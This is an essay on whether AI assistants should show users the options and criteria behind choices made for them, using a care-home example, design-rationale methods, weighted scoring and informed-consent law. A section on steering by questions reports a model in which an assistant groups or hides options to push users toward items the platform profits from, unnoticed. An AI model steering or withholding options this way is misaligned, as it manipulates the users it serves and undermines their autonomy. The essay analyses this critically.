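# Should AI assistants show users the alternatives and criteria behind the choices they make for them?

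## Choices an assistant makes unasked, and a method for laying them out

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user. Most requests leave something open that the assistant must decide before it can finish, such as how a program stores its data, when a trip departs, or who qualifies for a shortlist. An assistant makes an unstated choice when it decides without telling the user that there was anything to decide. Architects, planners and software designers faced the same problem with human experts long before language models existed. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, some of them developed ways to record the questions behind a design, the alternatives, and the reasons for preferring one. They called such a record a design rationale. It is an open question how much of this record an assistant should give its user.

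A woman writes to an assistant, "Pick a care home for my mother." Her mother lives a forty-minute drive away, in the town where she has spent most of her life. The assistant searches the web and names only one home, Home A, which is ten minutes from the woman's house. It includes a paragraph about the home's garden and friendly staff.

Even if every sentence of that reply is true, the assistant has settled several questions that the daughter never saw. It decided whether the home should be near her, since she will do the visiting, or near her mother's friends. It decided whether nearness matters more than the fee or the number and experience of the staff. It also decided which homes to consider. It may have looked only at homes with a website, or only at those advertising a vacancy, or left out nursing homes because the request did not mention nursing.

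### Four ways to respond

An assistant that meets an open question of this sort has four courses open to it.

- It can decide silently, as it did above.
- It can decide and disclose. The reply still names Home A, but adds that the assistant searched within fifteen minutes of the daughter's address and only among homes with a vacancy.
- It can recommend with alternatives and criteria. The reply names Home A, sets Home B, in the mother's own town, beside it, and explains that A is closer to the daughter while B has better staffing.
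- It can ask first. Before it searches at all, the assistant puts a clarifying question to the daughter: whom should the home be near?

If the assistant only discloses its choice, the daughter learns that it set a cutoff at fifteen minutes but not what the cutoff excluded, so she has no particular reason to object. A recommendation with alternatives and criteria gives her both that information and a basis for objecting. Laying out a choice means stating the question to be settled, the options, and the criteria for judging them, so that she could start from the same material and reach a different answer.

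Asking her a clarifying question leaves the decision to her, but also some of the work of making it. She can say right away whom the home should be near, but she may not know how much nearness matters to her until she has seen what she would give up for it.

One reply can mix all four. The assistant might ask about the location, recommend a home and one or two alternatives, briefly mention the vacancy filter, and say nothing about why it listed the fee per week rather than per month. Treating every choice the same way would be impractical, since even a short answer rests on dozens of small decisions about order, wording and units, and no reader wants to approve them one by one. The dispute is therefore over which response suits which choice. That depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, whether the user knows something the assistant cannot find out, and how much reading and answering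 the user will put up with.

### Wicked problems and IBIS

The method for laying out a choice goes back to Horst Rittel, a mathematician by training who taught design at Ulm and then Berkeley. He and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, gave the best-known account of why experts should not simply hand over solutions. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) separates "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Solving an equation, analysing a compound and finding a checkmate in five moves are tame problems, because both the task and the test of success are clear. Choosing a freeway's route, a tax rate or a school curriculum is a wicked problem, in the sense of tricky or malignant rather than evil.

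They listed ten properties of wicked problems. They had public policy in mind, but a family looking for a care home meets several of the ten on a small scale. Answers are better or worse rather than true or false, and the mother, the daughter and a brother who pays half the fee may each judge them differently. Nobody can test an answer right away, because its consequences run on for years. Trying out a home is risky, because moving a frail person and then moving her back can harm her. The search also has no natural end, so the family stops when it runs out of time, money or patience. It can't prove that it has thought of every solution.

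Other properties fit less well. Rittel and Webber held that every wicked problem is essentially unique, but most families choosing a home could learn a good deal from a neighbour who chose one last year. The homes within an hour's drive are also few enough to list. The choice probably falls between a wicked problem and a tame one, as many requests to an assistant must.

The first property on Rittel and Webber's list matters most for assistants, which is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Their example is poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may lie in the regional economy or in people's skills. If it lies in skills, the problem extends into the schools. It may also lie in poor health, which brings in the health services. Each diagnosis implies a treatment, so whoever formulates the problem has largely chosen the solution. Optimisation means defining a measure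 of success and searching for the option that scores highest on it. Rittel and Webber argued that the search is easier than deciding what may count as a solution and what the measure should be, which they called "the wicked part of the problem". Optimisation only starts to work after somebody has made those decisions. They thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame.

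They proposed replacing calculation by experts with an argument among the people concerned, in which ideas of the problem and the solution develop together through criticism. Rittel had already designed a tool for such arguments, the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Kunz and Rittel (1970) introduced in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*. The abstract, which the CogNexus Institute reproduces, describes IBIS as a support for political decision processes and mentions three manual versions that government agencies were trying out.

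An IBIS record starts from an issue, which is a question that needs an answer. People respond with positions and attach arguments for or against each one. In the care-home case, the issue might be where the mother should live. "Home A" is a position, "her daughter could visit every day" is an argument for it, and "it relies on agency staff" is an argument against it. That objection may raise another issue, such as how much changes of staff would upset the mother, and the network grows from there. The textbook chapter *HCI in the software process* explains that IBIS is meant for use during the meeting itself and preserves the order in which people raised and settled things.

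### Questions, options and criteria

Two decades later, the human-computer interaction researchers Allan MacLean, Richard Young, Victoria Bellotti and Thomas Moran adapted the idea to software design. They published their notation in 1991 as QOC, for Questions, Options and Criteria. It came out of a project on "design space analysis" that had been running since 1988, according to Naver Labs Europe's *Design Space Analysis*. The project was based on the idea that designers should produce a space of possible designs along with the one they build, because a finished product preserves none of the thinking that went into it.

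The notation has four parts:

- A question picks out a key issue in the design and so gives the alternatives a structure.
- An option is a possible answer to a question.
- A criterion is a standard by which people compare the options, such as cost or safety.
- An assessment is the link between an option and a criterion. A solid line means that the criterion speaks for the option, and a dashed line that it speaks against it.

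Options can lead to further questions. For instance, a designer who puts a program's commands in a menu then has to decide how to group them. The choice between a menu and a row of buttons is the textbook's example of a typical trade-off. Buttons keep every possible action in view, but a menu takes up less of the screen, so the designer has to judge which criterion matters more.

QOC closely resembles IBIS, but its criteria are separate from any one option, which matters when comparing options. An IBIS argument belongs to the position that provoked it, so somebody can object that Home A relies on agency staff without anyone asking about the staff at Home B. Listing "staffing" as a QOC criterion invites an assessment of both homes. AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, an online summary of the 1991 paper, adds that IBIS arguments capture a discussion as it happens and may ramble, whereas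 people can work out criteria after reflection. QOC's inventors therefore saw a QOC diagram as a condensed IBIS history that keeps only what matters to the logic.

The inventors of QOC called an analysis a coproduct of design, something that people make alongside the thing they are designing. It is therefore not a transcript, and it may contain a question that nobody in the team asked aloud, if the question helps to explain why the design is as it is. *HCI in the software process* instead describes the approach as a "post hoc" structuring of alternatives that the team has already considered. The difference matters for an assistant because working out the options and criteria while it is still choosing can change its choice, whereas if it writes them up afterwards, it can produce a respectable table for whatever home it had already picked.

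The same chapter includes a story, credited to Harold Thimbleby, about the problems an unasked question can cause. The designers of a microwave oven gave it a 12-hour clock. The people who tested it evidently thought in twelve hours too, so none of them had trouble. Buyers used to a 24-hour clock tried to enter times like 14:45 and could not. By the time the company found out, the oven was on sale and it could change only the manual. It seems nobody had asked whether the clock should run on twelve hours or twenty-four.

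### The care home in QOC

In *Perceptions of Design Rationale*, Jørgensen and Aboulafia describe five phases of building a QOC diagram, then report how a class of students managed them. The phases overlap, and designers go back and forth between them.

The first step is to identify relevant information. For the care home, this means inspection reports, fees, travel times, and whatever the mother has said about where she would like to live. The next step is to draft a rough QOC with the question "Which care home?", the options Home A and Home B, and some unordered criteria, such as "close by", "good staff", "good reviews" and "not too expensive".

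In the third phase, the designer adds detail to the space. One rule of thumb is to use options to generate questions. Suppose Home B offers a month's trial stay and Home A does not. That raises a question nobody had written down, whether the move has to be permanent from the start. Another rule is to include negative criteria as well as positive ones, which counters the habit of listing only a favourite's merits.

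The fourth phase tidies up. If the good reviews mostly praise the carers, then "good reviews" and "good staff" overlap and should become a single criterion. "Close by" has to become "close to the daughter" or "close to the mother's friends", and whoever does the tidying can hardly avoid noticing that these are different things. The fifth phase is the decision. Suppose that the daughter wants the home near herself. The diagram then comes to this:

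| | Near the daughter | Staffing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | for | against | for |
| Home B | against | for | against |

An assistant could fit this table into a few lines of a reply, and it would tell the daughter far more than the paragraph about the garden did. But it does not settle the choice. Home A has two marks in its favour and Home B has one, but counting them would be a mistake because the marks are relative, so a home that is a few pounds a week cheaper gets the same "for" as one at half the price. *HCI in the software process* similarly criticises QOC because it cannot show that one criterion is more important than another, and because it can be very hard to tell from a diagram which option comes out best. The chapter allows that a richer language might help, but people may then find it too difficult to use.

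### Adding weights

The usual remedy is to attach numbers. These were a later addition to QOC, though the idea of weighing reasons is far older. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues, in *Comparing and integrating argumentation-based with matrix-based decision support in Arg&Dec*, trace it to a letter by Benjamin Franklin about listing pros and cons. They also describe the decision matrix that engineers use, which extends the table above. Each criterion gets a weight between 0 and 1, each mark becomes +1, −1 or 0, and an option's score is the sum of its marks, each multiplied by its criterion's weight.

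A full weighted sum replaces the marks with ratings, so that a small advantage counts for less than a large one. Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, uses a version of QOC in this form, as a pattern of reasoning in which to train language models. The formula is

Score(option) = sum over all criteria of (weight of the criterion × rating of the option on it).

In this example, the two homes get ratings from 0 to 10, and higher is always better, so a high rating on cost means a low fee. The two right-hand columns give the totals for two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the order nearness, staffing, cost.

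| | Near the daughter | Staffing | Cost | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Home B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

With a weight of 0.5 on nearness and 0.3 on staffing, Home A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, and Home B scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.7. If the ratings stay the same but staffing gets 0.6 and nearness only 0.2, Home B wins by 7.2 to 6.0.

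We can find where the winner changes by keeping the weight of cost at 0.2 and calling the weight of nearness *w*, which leaves 0.8 − *w* for staffing. Home A then scores 9*w* + 5(0.8 − *w*) + 1.2, or 5.2 + 4*w*. Home B scores 4*w* + 9(0.8 − *w*) + 1.0, or 8.2 − 5*w*. The scores are equal when 9*w* = 3, so Home A wins if nearness weighs more than one third, and Home B wins if it weighs less.

This number is probably more useful to the daughter than either total. Few people could say whether they give nearness a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, and she doesn't have to, because Home A ranks first at either weight. She only needs to know whether her weight for nearness is above or below a third, or in plainer terms, whether having her mother close by is worth a clear step down in staffing. The last of the eight steps in the British government's handbook *Multi-criteria analysis* is a check of this kind,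 which varies the weights and ratings to see whether the ranking holds.

The handbook adds that a weighted sum is valid only if a person can rate the options on one criterion without knowing how they did on the others. In its example, enjoyment of a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, not on the sum of their amounts. A choice between care homes may well break this condition. Nearness matters much more when a home is short of staff, because a daughter who lives close by can drop in every evening and notice if something is wrong.

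The handbook offers two simple solutions. The analyst can merge the entangled criteria into one, or can set a minimum on a criterion and reject every option that falls below it, however well that option does on the others. In the example, a minimum for staffing makes sense anyway, because no amount of convenience makes up for a home that cannot look after its residents safely. In a weighted sum, a short drive could offset almost any weakness.

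A weight also means little without the scale it multiplies. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes two kinds of scale. One runs from the worst to the best performance likely in decisions of that general type, and the other runs only from the worst to the best of the options at hand. On the second kind, with two homes to compare, Home A would get full marks for cost and Home B none, although their fees are nearly the same. According to the handbook, the ranking should be the same on either scale, but that holds only if someone resets the weights to match. If the assistant changed the scale and kept the weights, the ranking would flip at a nearness weight of 0.30 instead of 0.33, a small shift that no user would notice.

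A government team using the handbook would argue over the numbers for an afternoon, but in current systems a language model often produces them itself. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its model to identify three to five criteria, derive their weights by comparing them in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, score the alternatives in the same way, and select the best. *CritLens* (2026), a tool for choosing products from their reviews, has a model draft four to six main criteria with two to four subcriteria each, for a total of 8 to 24 subcriteria, before the user has expressed any preference. The tool then checks the model's comparisons for consistency and gives them to a person to review.

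A table like this can contain more unstated choices than the one-line answer it replaces. The care-home example has six ratings and three weights. If the assistant made up all nine numbers, the daughter has received its opinion about her own priorities, presented as a precise score. The arithmetic is useful to her when she sets the weights, or when the reply at least shows how much they would have to change to alter the answer.

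### What the table leaves out

Even if the daughter supplies the weights herself and the sums are right, four things can still mislead her, and she can't see any of them in the numbers.

The assistant may miss some options. For example, it might never find a Home C, rated 7 for nearness, 8 for staffing and 6 for cost, because the home has no website. With the weight on cost still at 0.2, Home C would beat both of the others whenever nearness weighs more than 0.15 and less than 0.48. That range covers most of the weights a reasonable person is likely to choose, including the one at which the daughter was struggling to choose between A and B. Adjusting the weights would not have revealed Home C. Rittel and Webber remarked that nobody can prove a list of solutions complete, and in a case like this the missing option may be the best home in the district.

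Identifying the options is the second step in the handbook's method, but the handbook warns that analysts may have to return to it, and suggests looking for new options that combine the strong points of existing ones. It also reports the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's view that people do better to decide what they want before they look at the options. An assistant that begins with a web search and derives its criteria from the results works in the opposite order, so its criteria will tend to be whatever the homes' own websites cover.

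Criteria may overlap, and this can change which option ranks first. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for nearness, 0.5 for staffing and 0.2 for cost, so that Home B leads by 6.7 to 6.4. Adding a fourth criterion, "ease of visiting", with a weight of only 0.1 and the same ratings as nearness, which it largely repeats, puts Home A ahead by 7.3 to 7.1. The weights now add up to 1.1, but dividing both totals by 1.1 would not change their order. The new criterion looks sensible, and the user has no obvious reason to suspect it.

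*Multi-criteria analysis* gives a test for such cases, which is to ask whether the person would still prefer one of two options if they were equal on everything except the suspect criterion. For example, if two homes are equally near but one is easier to visit because it has no fixed visiting hours, then ease of visiting measures something that distance does not, and it should stay as a criterion. The answer depends on what the person values, so the assistant cannot run the test alone.

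The ratings may be doubtful. With most of the weight on staffing, Home B won by 7.2 to 6.0. If Home A's staffing rating were 7 instead of 5, the two homes would tie. Whether A deserves a 5 or a 7 may depend on a single inspection report from eighteen months ago. A language model's ratings may also be biased. *CritLens* cites earlier work which found that strong models' preferences agree well with people's but also show position and verbosity biases. The order and length of the texts affect the judgement, so a home could gain a point because its brochure is longer.

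Aurisicchio and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the matrix, which shows how the totals follow from the cell values but not where those values came from. A zero is especially hard to interpret because it may mean that an option is average, that the criterion does not apply to it, that nobody had the information, or that somebody preferred not to judge.

Their alternative gives every position and argument in an IBIS network a base score between 0 and 1, so that readers can still see the dispute behind the final score. Arguments against a position lower its score, arguments in favour raise it, and where there are both, the method averages the two results. For example, Home A might start at 0.5, with "her daughter could visit every day" at 0.8 in its favour and "it relies on agency staff" at 0.6 against it. The objection alone would reduce the score to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, the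 support alone would raise it to 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9, and the average is 0.55.

The daughter then learns that the home hired six permanent carers in the spring, and enters this, at 0.5, as an argument against the objection. The objection falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and Home A rises to about 0.63. In a matrix, the same news might change a 5 to a 6 without recording why. But Aurisicchio and colleagues concede that a network doesn't show which arguments are missing, whereas a matrix shows gaps as empty cells. As a rough rule, they suggest a matrix for small, tame problems, a network for the rest, and converting one to the other for cases in between.

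Finally, the question at the top also involves a choice, because all the ratings assumed that "near" meant near the daughter. If it should mean near the mother's friends, the homes' ratings for nearness roughly swap, to 4 for Home A and 9 for Home B. Home B then wins by 8.2 to 4.7 with half the weight on nearness, and by 8.2 to 5.0 with most of the weight on staffing. Even if the assistant had shown the daughter every weight and let her adjust them all, she would still have been using the wrong ratings. Asking her at the start what "near" meant would have prevented this.

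The wording of a request can also exclude alternatives. "Which care home?" leaves out a visiting carer, a flat with a warden, or a move into the daughter's spare room. "How can my mother live safely?" includes all of these, along with options the family may have ruled out months ago for reasons it doesn't want to explain to an assistant. Rittel and Webber noticed that people tend to place a problem below their own level. A police chief asked what is wrong with the police, for example, will probably mention a lack of equipment. They advised settling a problem at as high a level as possible, but admitted that a broader question is harder to act on and that logic cannot determine the right level. An assistant that lays out a choice also has to pick a level, and the user will usually have picked one already, in this case by asking for a care home.

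## Whether showing the choice protects the user's autonomy

Suppose the daughter never hears of Home B, moves her mother into Home A, and it turns out well. She asked for a home and got a good one, so it isn't obvious that she has lost anything. The usual answer is that she has lost some autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines personal autonomy as a person's capacity to make her own decisions and act on them. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer describes a common view that this capacity limits what other people may do to a competent adult. On that view, anyone who needs my consent and does not seek it fails to respect me. The assistant could fail to respect the daughter in this way however good the home is.

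### Delegating a choice knowingly

The simplest argument for showing the choice concerns authorship:

1. A choice is a person's own only if she could have weighed it by her own reasons.
2. She cannot weigh a choice if she does not know that anyone is making it.
3. An assistant that makes an unstated choice leaves her in that position.
4. So the choice is not her own, although she has to live with the result.

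The words "could have" make the first premise fairly modest, since it requires only that the daughter had the chance to deliberate. If the reply mentions that the assistant searched within fifteen minutes of her address, she has some chance, because she can ask about homes farther away. She has a better chance if the reply shows her Home B.

The argument also applies to fewer choices than it may seem to, because the view Lillehammer describes is about being the primary judge of how one's own life goes. Whether a reply lists fees by the week or the month has no bearing on that. In this example, the life is also mostly the mother's, so showing the choice to the daughter makes her better informed about a decision that her mother might have a stronger claim to make. At most, it makes the daughter more likely to consult her mother, which she has little reason to do when the reply contains only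 one home.

A more serious difficulty is that a person who tells an assistant to pick has already decided that she would rather not do it herself. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that institutions that override this wish and insist on an active choice may well be acting paternalistically, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism". It is mild and often attractive if people may decline to choose and take a default instead, but not if they have to choose. An assistant that refused to name any home until the daughter had ranked five criteria would be paternalistic in the stronger sense.

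The philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned whether extra options are harmless in *Is more choice better than less?* (2012), an essay that goes back to the early 1980s. He rejected the assumption, described in Pomona College's course page *Dworkin on Choice*, that an extra option can never hurt because you can ignore it if you don't want it and are better off if you do. Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, counts seven harms of added choice in Dworkin's work, including the burden of making the decision, responsibility for the choice and pressure to conform. Stanners adds two from the philosopher David Velleman, one of which affects people who would prefer to have something by default.

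This last harm could arise if the assistant adds that the mother could move into the daughter's spare room. Before the suggestion, the two of them simply lived apart. If the daughter declines, she has turned her mother away, and her brother may ask her why. Ignoring the suggestion would not put her back where she was. Dworkin's essay is about having options, and the spare room existed before the assistant mentioned it. The objection still applies, because responsibility and social pressure come with knowing about an option.

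The standard reply is that people can knowingly delegate a decision only if they know someone is making it. The daughter asked the assistant to compare care homes, but she probably did not ask it to judge whether her own visits mattered more than her mother's friendships.

Taken literally, this reply implies that people who hire an architect are not delegating the many decisions they could not name, though they clearly are. A more defensible version is that a person can delegate a class of decisions if she has a fair idea of what belongs to it. The assistant may then decide silently where she would expect it to, but it should tell her about any choice that would surprise her. The daughter would probably expect it to skip homes that are full, but she would not expect it to leave out the town where her mother lives.

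This version also suits people who dislike choosing, since they can read one sentence about the assumption and move on. It does not help in the spare room case, where even a tactful hint causes the harm. An assistant may have good reason not to mention such an option until the user brings up alternatives to a home.

Sunstein argues that whether people should choose depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. A companion paper, *Active Choosing or Default Rules* (2014), says a default is better when the area is complex, difficult and unfamiliar. Asking people to choose is better when they understand the area well, their situations differ, and whoever sets the default knows too little to set it accurately. Choosing a care home meets some of the conditions for each. Most families have never done it, but their situations differ a great deal, and the assistant knows almost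 nothing about the family it is helping.

The conflict mostly goes away if we apply the conditions to each question instead of to the whole task. Families are unlikely to have considered how many carers a home needs at night, and the answer is much the same for everybody, so a default will do. But only the family knows whom the mother would miss, so the assistant should leave that question to them.

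The harm from not asking the user about a choice can be smaller or far larger than the effort of answering a question about it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant has put a shortlist in an order the user dislikes, and that she needs a minute to re-sort it. Without a question, she loses twelve seconds on average, which is probably less time than she would need to read and answer one. If there is the same chance that the assistant has searched in the wrong town, a question takes no longer to answer, but without it the mistake might come to light only after a frail woman has moved.

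### The analogy with informed consent

Doctors faced this problem before AI assistants did, and courts have turned respect for autonomy into a fairly exact rule about what an expert must disclose. The leading British case is the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her consultant, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. McLellan thought that a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not consider to be in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulder stuck, and he was short of oxygen for twelve minutes. He has cerebral palsy, and a planned caesarean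 would have prevented any injury.

Like an assistant's, McLellan's advice rested on several unstated choices. She would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, a threshold she had lowered from the customary 4.5 because her patient was so small. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but that was the weight at 38 weeks. She had arranged to induce labour five days after that, when her own method would have put the weight over 4. She also ignored the scan's 10% margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant operating on nearly all diabetic women. She told Mrs Montgomery that she would be able to deliver vaginally, but the baby weighed 4.25 kilograms.

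Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The lower courts held that this did not oblige McLellan to explain the risks, because Mrs Montgomery had not asked about specific risks. They also applied the older rule, which lets a doctor stay silent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts that as proper.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule for advice to patients. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

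The judges distinguished finding out which treatments exist and how dangerous they are, which takes medical skill, from deciding whether to discuss them with the patient. That decision is not purely medical, because the patient may have non-medical reasons for accepting one risk and refusing another. The doctor can still recommend a treatment and explain why, after making sure that the patient knows the considerations for and against each option. This is very close to an assistant giving a recommendation along with the alternatives and criteria.

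An expert who acts for someone must tell her about reasonable alternatives, because weighing them is up to her. That duty may not extend to AI assistants, which act for their users in a different way. The court in Mrs Montgomery's case was concerned with treatment that interferes with a patient's body, and nothing comparable happens when an assistant chooses a font. Most of an assistant's work is also easy to redo, whereas Mrs Montgomery could not repeat the birth. And a doctor makes a handful of such decisions for each patient, while an assistant writing a program may make hundreds in an hour.

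The materiality test resolves much of this. A reasonable person attaches no significance to the font of a shopping list, so the assistant doesn't have to disclose anything about that choice. The duty to disclose shrinks as the stakes fall, so there is no need to draw a line between medicine and everything else.

The second half of the test covers people with unusual circumstances. The judges took it from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which an operation risked blinding a patient's only good eye. Similarly, a font may matter to a reader with dyslexia. McLellan saw her patient every fortnight and knew she was anxious, but an assistant may have only one sentence from a stranger, so it often cannot tell what this user would find significant. That seems to me a stronger reason to ask a clarifying question than to give a longer list.

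The court considered the objection that some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear about everything that might go wrong. It answered that a patient may decline the discussion, just as people ignore the leaflet that comes with their medicine. Because the leaflet is in the box, anyone who leaves it unread knows roughly what she is skipping, so this is another case of knowing delegation.

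The judges answered the complaint that consultations are too short by saying that the law has to make even hurried doctors pause. This is less convincing for assistants, because many people use them to save time. But the judges did not call for long explanations, and they warned against "bombarding the patient with technical information" and routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. An assistant that listed eleven criteria and asked the daughter to confirm them would make both mistakes.

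The court's limits on withholding information apply better to AI assistants. A doctor may keep quiet about a risk if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, but not to stop her from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise. McLellan had kept quiet to prevent such a choice. An assistant would do the same if it left out Home B because the daughter might like it and the assistant rated it the worse home.

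*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The Supreme Court considered this in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), where a doctor had not mentioned a treatment that the doctor did not consider reasonable. According to Westphal, in *Which alternative treatment options must a doctor discuss with a patient?*, the court confirmed that this is a matter of clinical judgment, and a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor's view. The medical profession therefore decides which options the patient gets to weigh. That may be acceptable in medicine, where other doctors can testify about which options should have been included. There is no comparable body of opinion on how to draw up a shortlist of care homes, so the daughter depends on the assistant's list far more than a patient depends on her doctor's.

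### Steering by questions

*Controlling the Conversation*, by Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) of Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, uses a mathematical model rather than participants to work out how much power this gives an assistant. In the model, the platform that runs the assistant earns a different amount from each item the user might choose. The user knows nothing about the items at first. The assistant's first question divides them into groups. The user learns how much each group is worth to her on average and picks the best one. The next question divides that group, and so on until one item remains.

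For example, suppose four care homes would be worth 9, 7, 2 and 2 to the daughter, and the platform earns most from the one worth 7. The assistant asks whether she would like that home or something else. "Something else" is worth (9 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 4.3, on average, so she takes the home worth 7 and never finds out about the one worth 9. With the same homes and the same tastes, she would have chosen the best home if the assistant had singled it out instead, because the other three average about 3.7.

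Banchio and colleagues prove that a single question of this form can make the user choose any item worth at least the average of the whole set. No series of questions can lead her to an item below that average, because the group she picks contains something at least as good as the group's average, and she moves towards it. The daughter could miss the best home but would not end up with one of the two bad ones.

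They also prove that the user never wishes she had answered an earlier question differently. The daughter preferred 7 to an average of 4.3, so she has no regrets and would presumably rate the assistant well. A company that relied on such ratings would not notice the steering.

Not knowing the user's tastes limits what the platform can earn. If it always recommends items in the same order, it may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what it would earn if it knew them. It does better by choosing its first recommendation at random. Suppose it would earn 10 from any one of three homes and 1 from the fourth. If it recommends each of the three first with a probability of one third, it can expect at least 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40% of what it would earn if it knew her tastes. With *n* items, the best random policy guarantees more than 1/(*n* − 1) of that amount. In the example, knowing her tastes would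 also give the platform the rest, up to 60%, which suggests that an assistant could steer a user better the more it remembers about her.

In one version of the model, the platform can hide items. If the user takes recommendations at face value and knows nothing about what is missing, the platform does best by showing her only the item it prefers. That reply would look just like the one that named Home A. But if she can tell how good the hidden items are on average, and can leave to get them elsewhere, the platform never gains by hiding them. Even a rough idea of what else exists protects her from having items hidden, although the platform can still steer her with its questions.

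Whoever picks the options and the questions steers the outcome. This is another argument for showing the choice, since a single recommendation leaves all of the picking to the assistant, but somebody also has to pick the options and criteria in a table. An assistant that compares two homes under three headings has divided up the possibilities just as surely as one that asks "this home or something else?" Banchio makes a similar point about restaurants in an article for Bocconi University. When an assistant asks whether you prefer meat or fish, you make the final decision, but the assistant has already chosen which questions to ask and in what order. A table might even make this worse, because a daughter who has set the weights herself is likely to regard the result as entirely her own.

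I don't think it follows that all layouts are equally bad. The daughter in the example would have taken the home worth 9 if the assistant had listed all four separately, with their true worth to her. In the model, the assistant steers the user by grouping options together or leaving them out. With thirty homes in reach, an assistant can't usefully list them all, but it can explain how it narrowed them to three. The model also doesn't let the user challenge a question, whereas a real user can ask to see homes more than fifteen minutes away if the reply mentions that limit.

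If some influence is unavoidable, we need a standard for how much and what kind is acceptable. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an AI system should influence a user's political opinions the way a deliberative poll on the same topic would. In such a poll, randomly chosen citizens who disagree discuss policy questions, and the organisers measure their views before and after. The equivalent for the daughter might be a day spent with inspectors, carers and families who have faced the same choice. Nobody could measure the effect of such a day for every request, and the organisers would still steer her by choosing whom to invite, but the influence would at least come from people who disagree with one another.

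### When the criteria run out

Even with a complete list of alternatives and fair criteria, the daughter may not know what to do. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) distinguishes easy, hard and transformative choices and asks what an AI system can contribute to each. Villiger assumes a rational user and an unbiased system, so the conclusions describe the best case.

In an easy choice, the options have a ranking, even if the person has not worked it out yet. They can find it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results for each option. AI can speed up the search and improve the estimates. It can be rational to take a recommended film without looking further, because finding a better one would take more time than it is worth. Showing the alternatives matters least in these choices. But Villiger points out that a recommender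 system can become more accurate by changing people's tastes, since viewers often come to like the kind of film it keeps showing them.

Villiger's account of hard choices draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if they are comparable and similarly important, but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal either. A common test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose Home B cut its fee by five pounds a week and the daughter was still torn. If the homes had been exactly equal before, the discount would have settled the choice, so they were not equal.

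In such a case the existing reasons do not determine an answer. Chang says a person can either commit, by putting her will behind some feature of an option and so giving herself a new reason for it, or drift, by picking an option without endorsing anything about it. In Villiger's example, someone must become either a physician or a philosopher. If helping others and pursuing the truth are on a par, she might commit by deciding to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for other people's well-being.

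Whether a choice is easy or hard changes what the weights in a table mean. In the earlier example, Home A won if nearness weighed more than a third. If the choice is easy, the daughter has a weight for nearness, and the assistant might estimate it from what it knows about her. If the choice is hard, she has no such weight until she commits, so an assistant that fills in 0.5 makes that commitment for her. Villiger argues that AI restricts our autonomy when it mistakes hard choices for easy ones, and that this would happen most in life-altering decisions, where fundamental values tend to conflict.

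Past behaviour does not help the assistant tell the difference, because someone who once committed to tennis over football will choose tennis again, just as someone who always preferred it will. Villiger suggests programming the system to look for signs of parity instead: the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. The choice between nearness to the daughter and nearness to her mother's friends would probably qualify.

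An assistant can still help with a hard choice. The user may reach a reason of her own by talking it through, or adopt one from the assistant's text. Villiger argues that this doesn't make the assistant the real author, because the text becomes a reason only when the person recognises and endorses it, and simply doing what ChatGPT recommends would not count. I find the distinction sound but hard to apply. If the daughter reads that she could visit every day and thinks "yes, that's it", she may not know whether she has committed to something or merely agreed with a well-written sentence.

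Philosophers also dispute whether parity exists. Villiger mentions three other explanations of hard choices: we lack some relevant fact, our terms are vague, or the values are not comparable at all. If the daughter only lacks a fact, the assistant should find it for her, and she doesn't need to make a commitment. But under any of these explanations, she has to know that there are two serious candidates before she can look for the fact or make the commitment. Villiger also allows that people who can't or don't want to choose may use AI in place of a coin toss. That seems fine to me, as long as they know they are using it that way.

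The philosopher L. A. Paul describes another kind of choice, which she calls transformative. Her best-known example is having a child. People can't know what being a parent is like for them until they are one, and becoming one may also change what they care about. Moving into a care home is arguably such a choice for the mother. The assistant could collect the experiences of a thousand residents, but Villiger doubts that this would give her a usable number. Each person's values have their own scale, so she can't interpret other people's figures unless their scales share at least two fixed points with hers, just as she couldn't interpret a temperature of 40 without knowing where the scale puts freezing and boiling.

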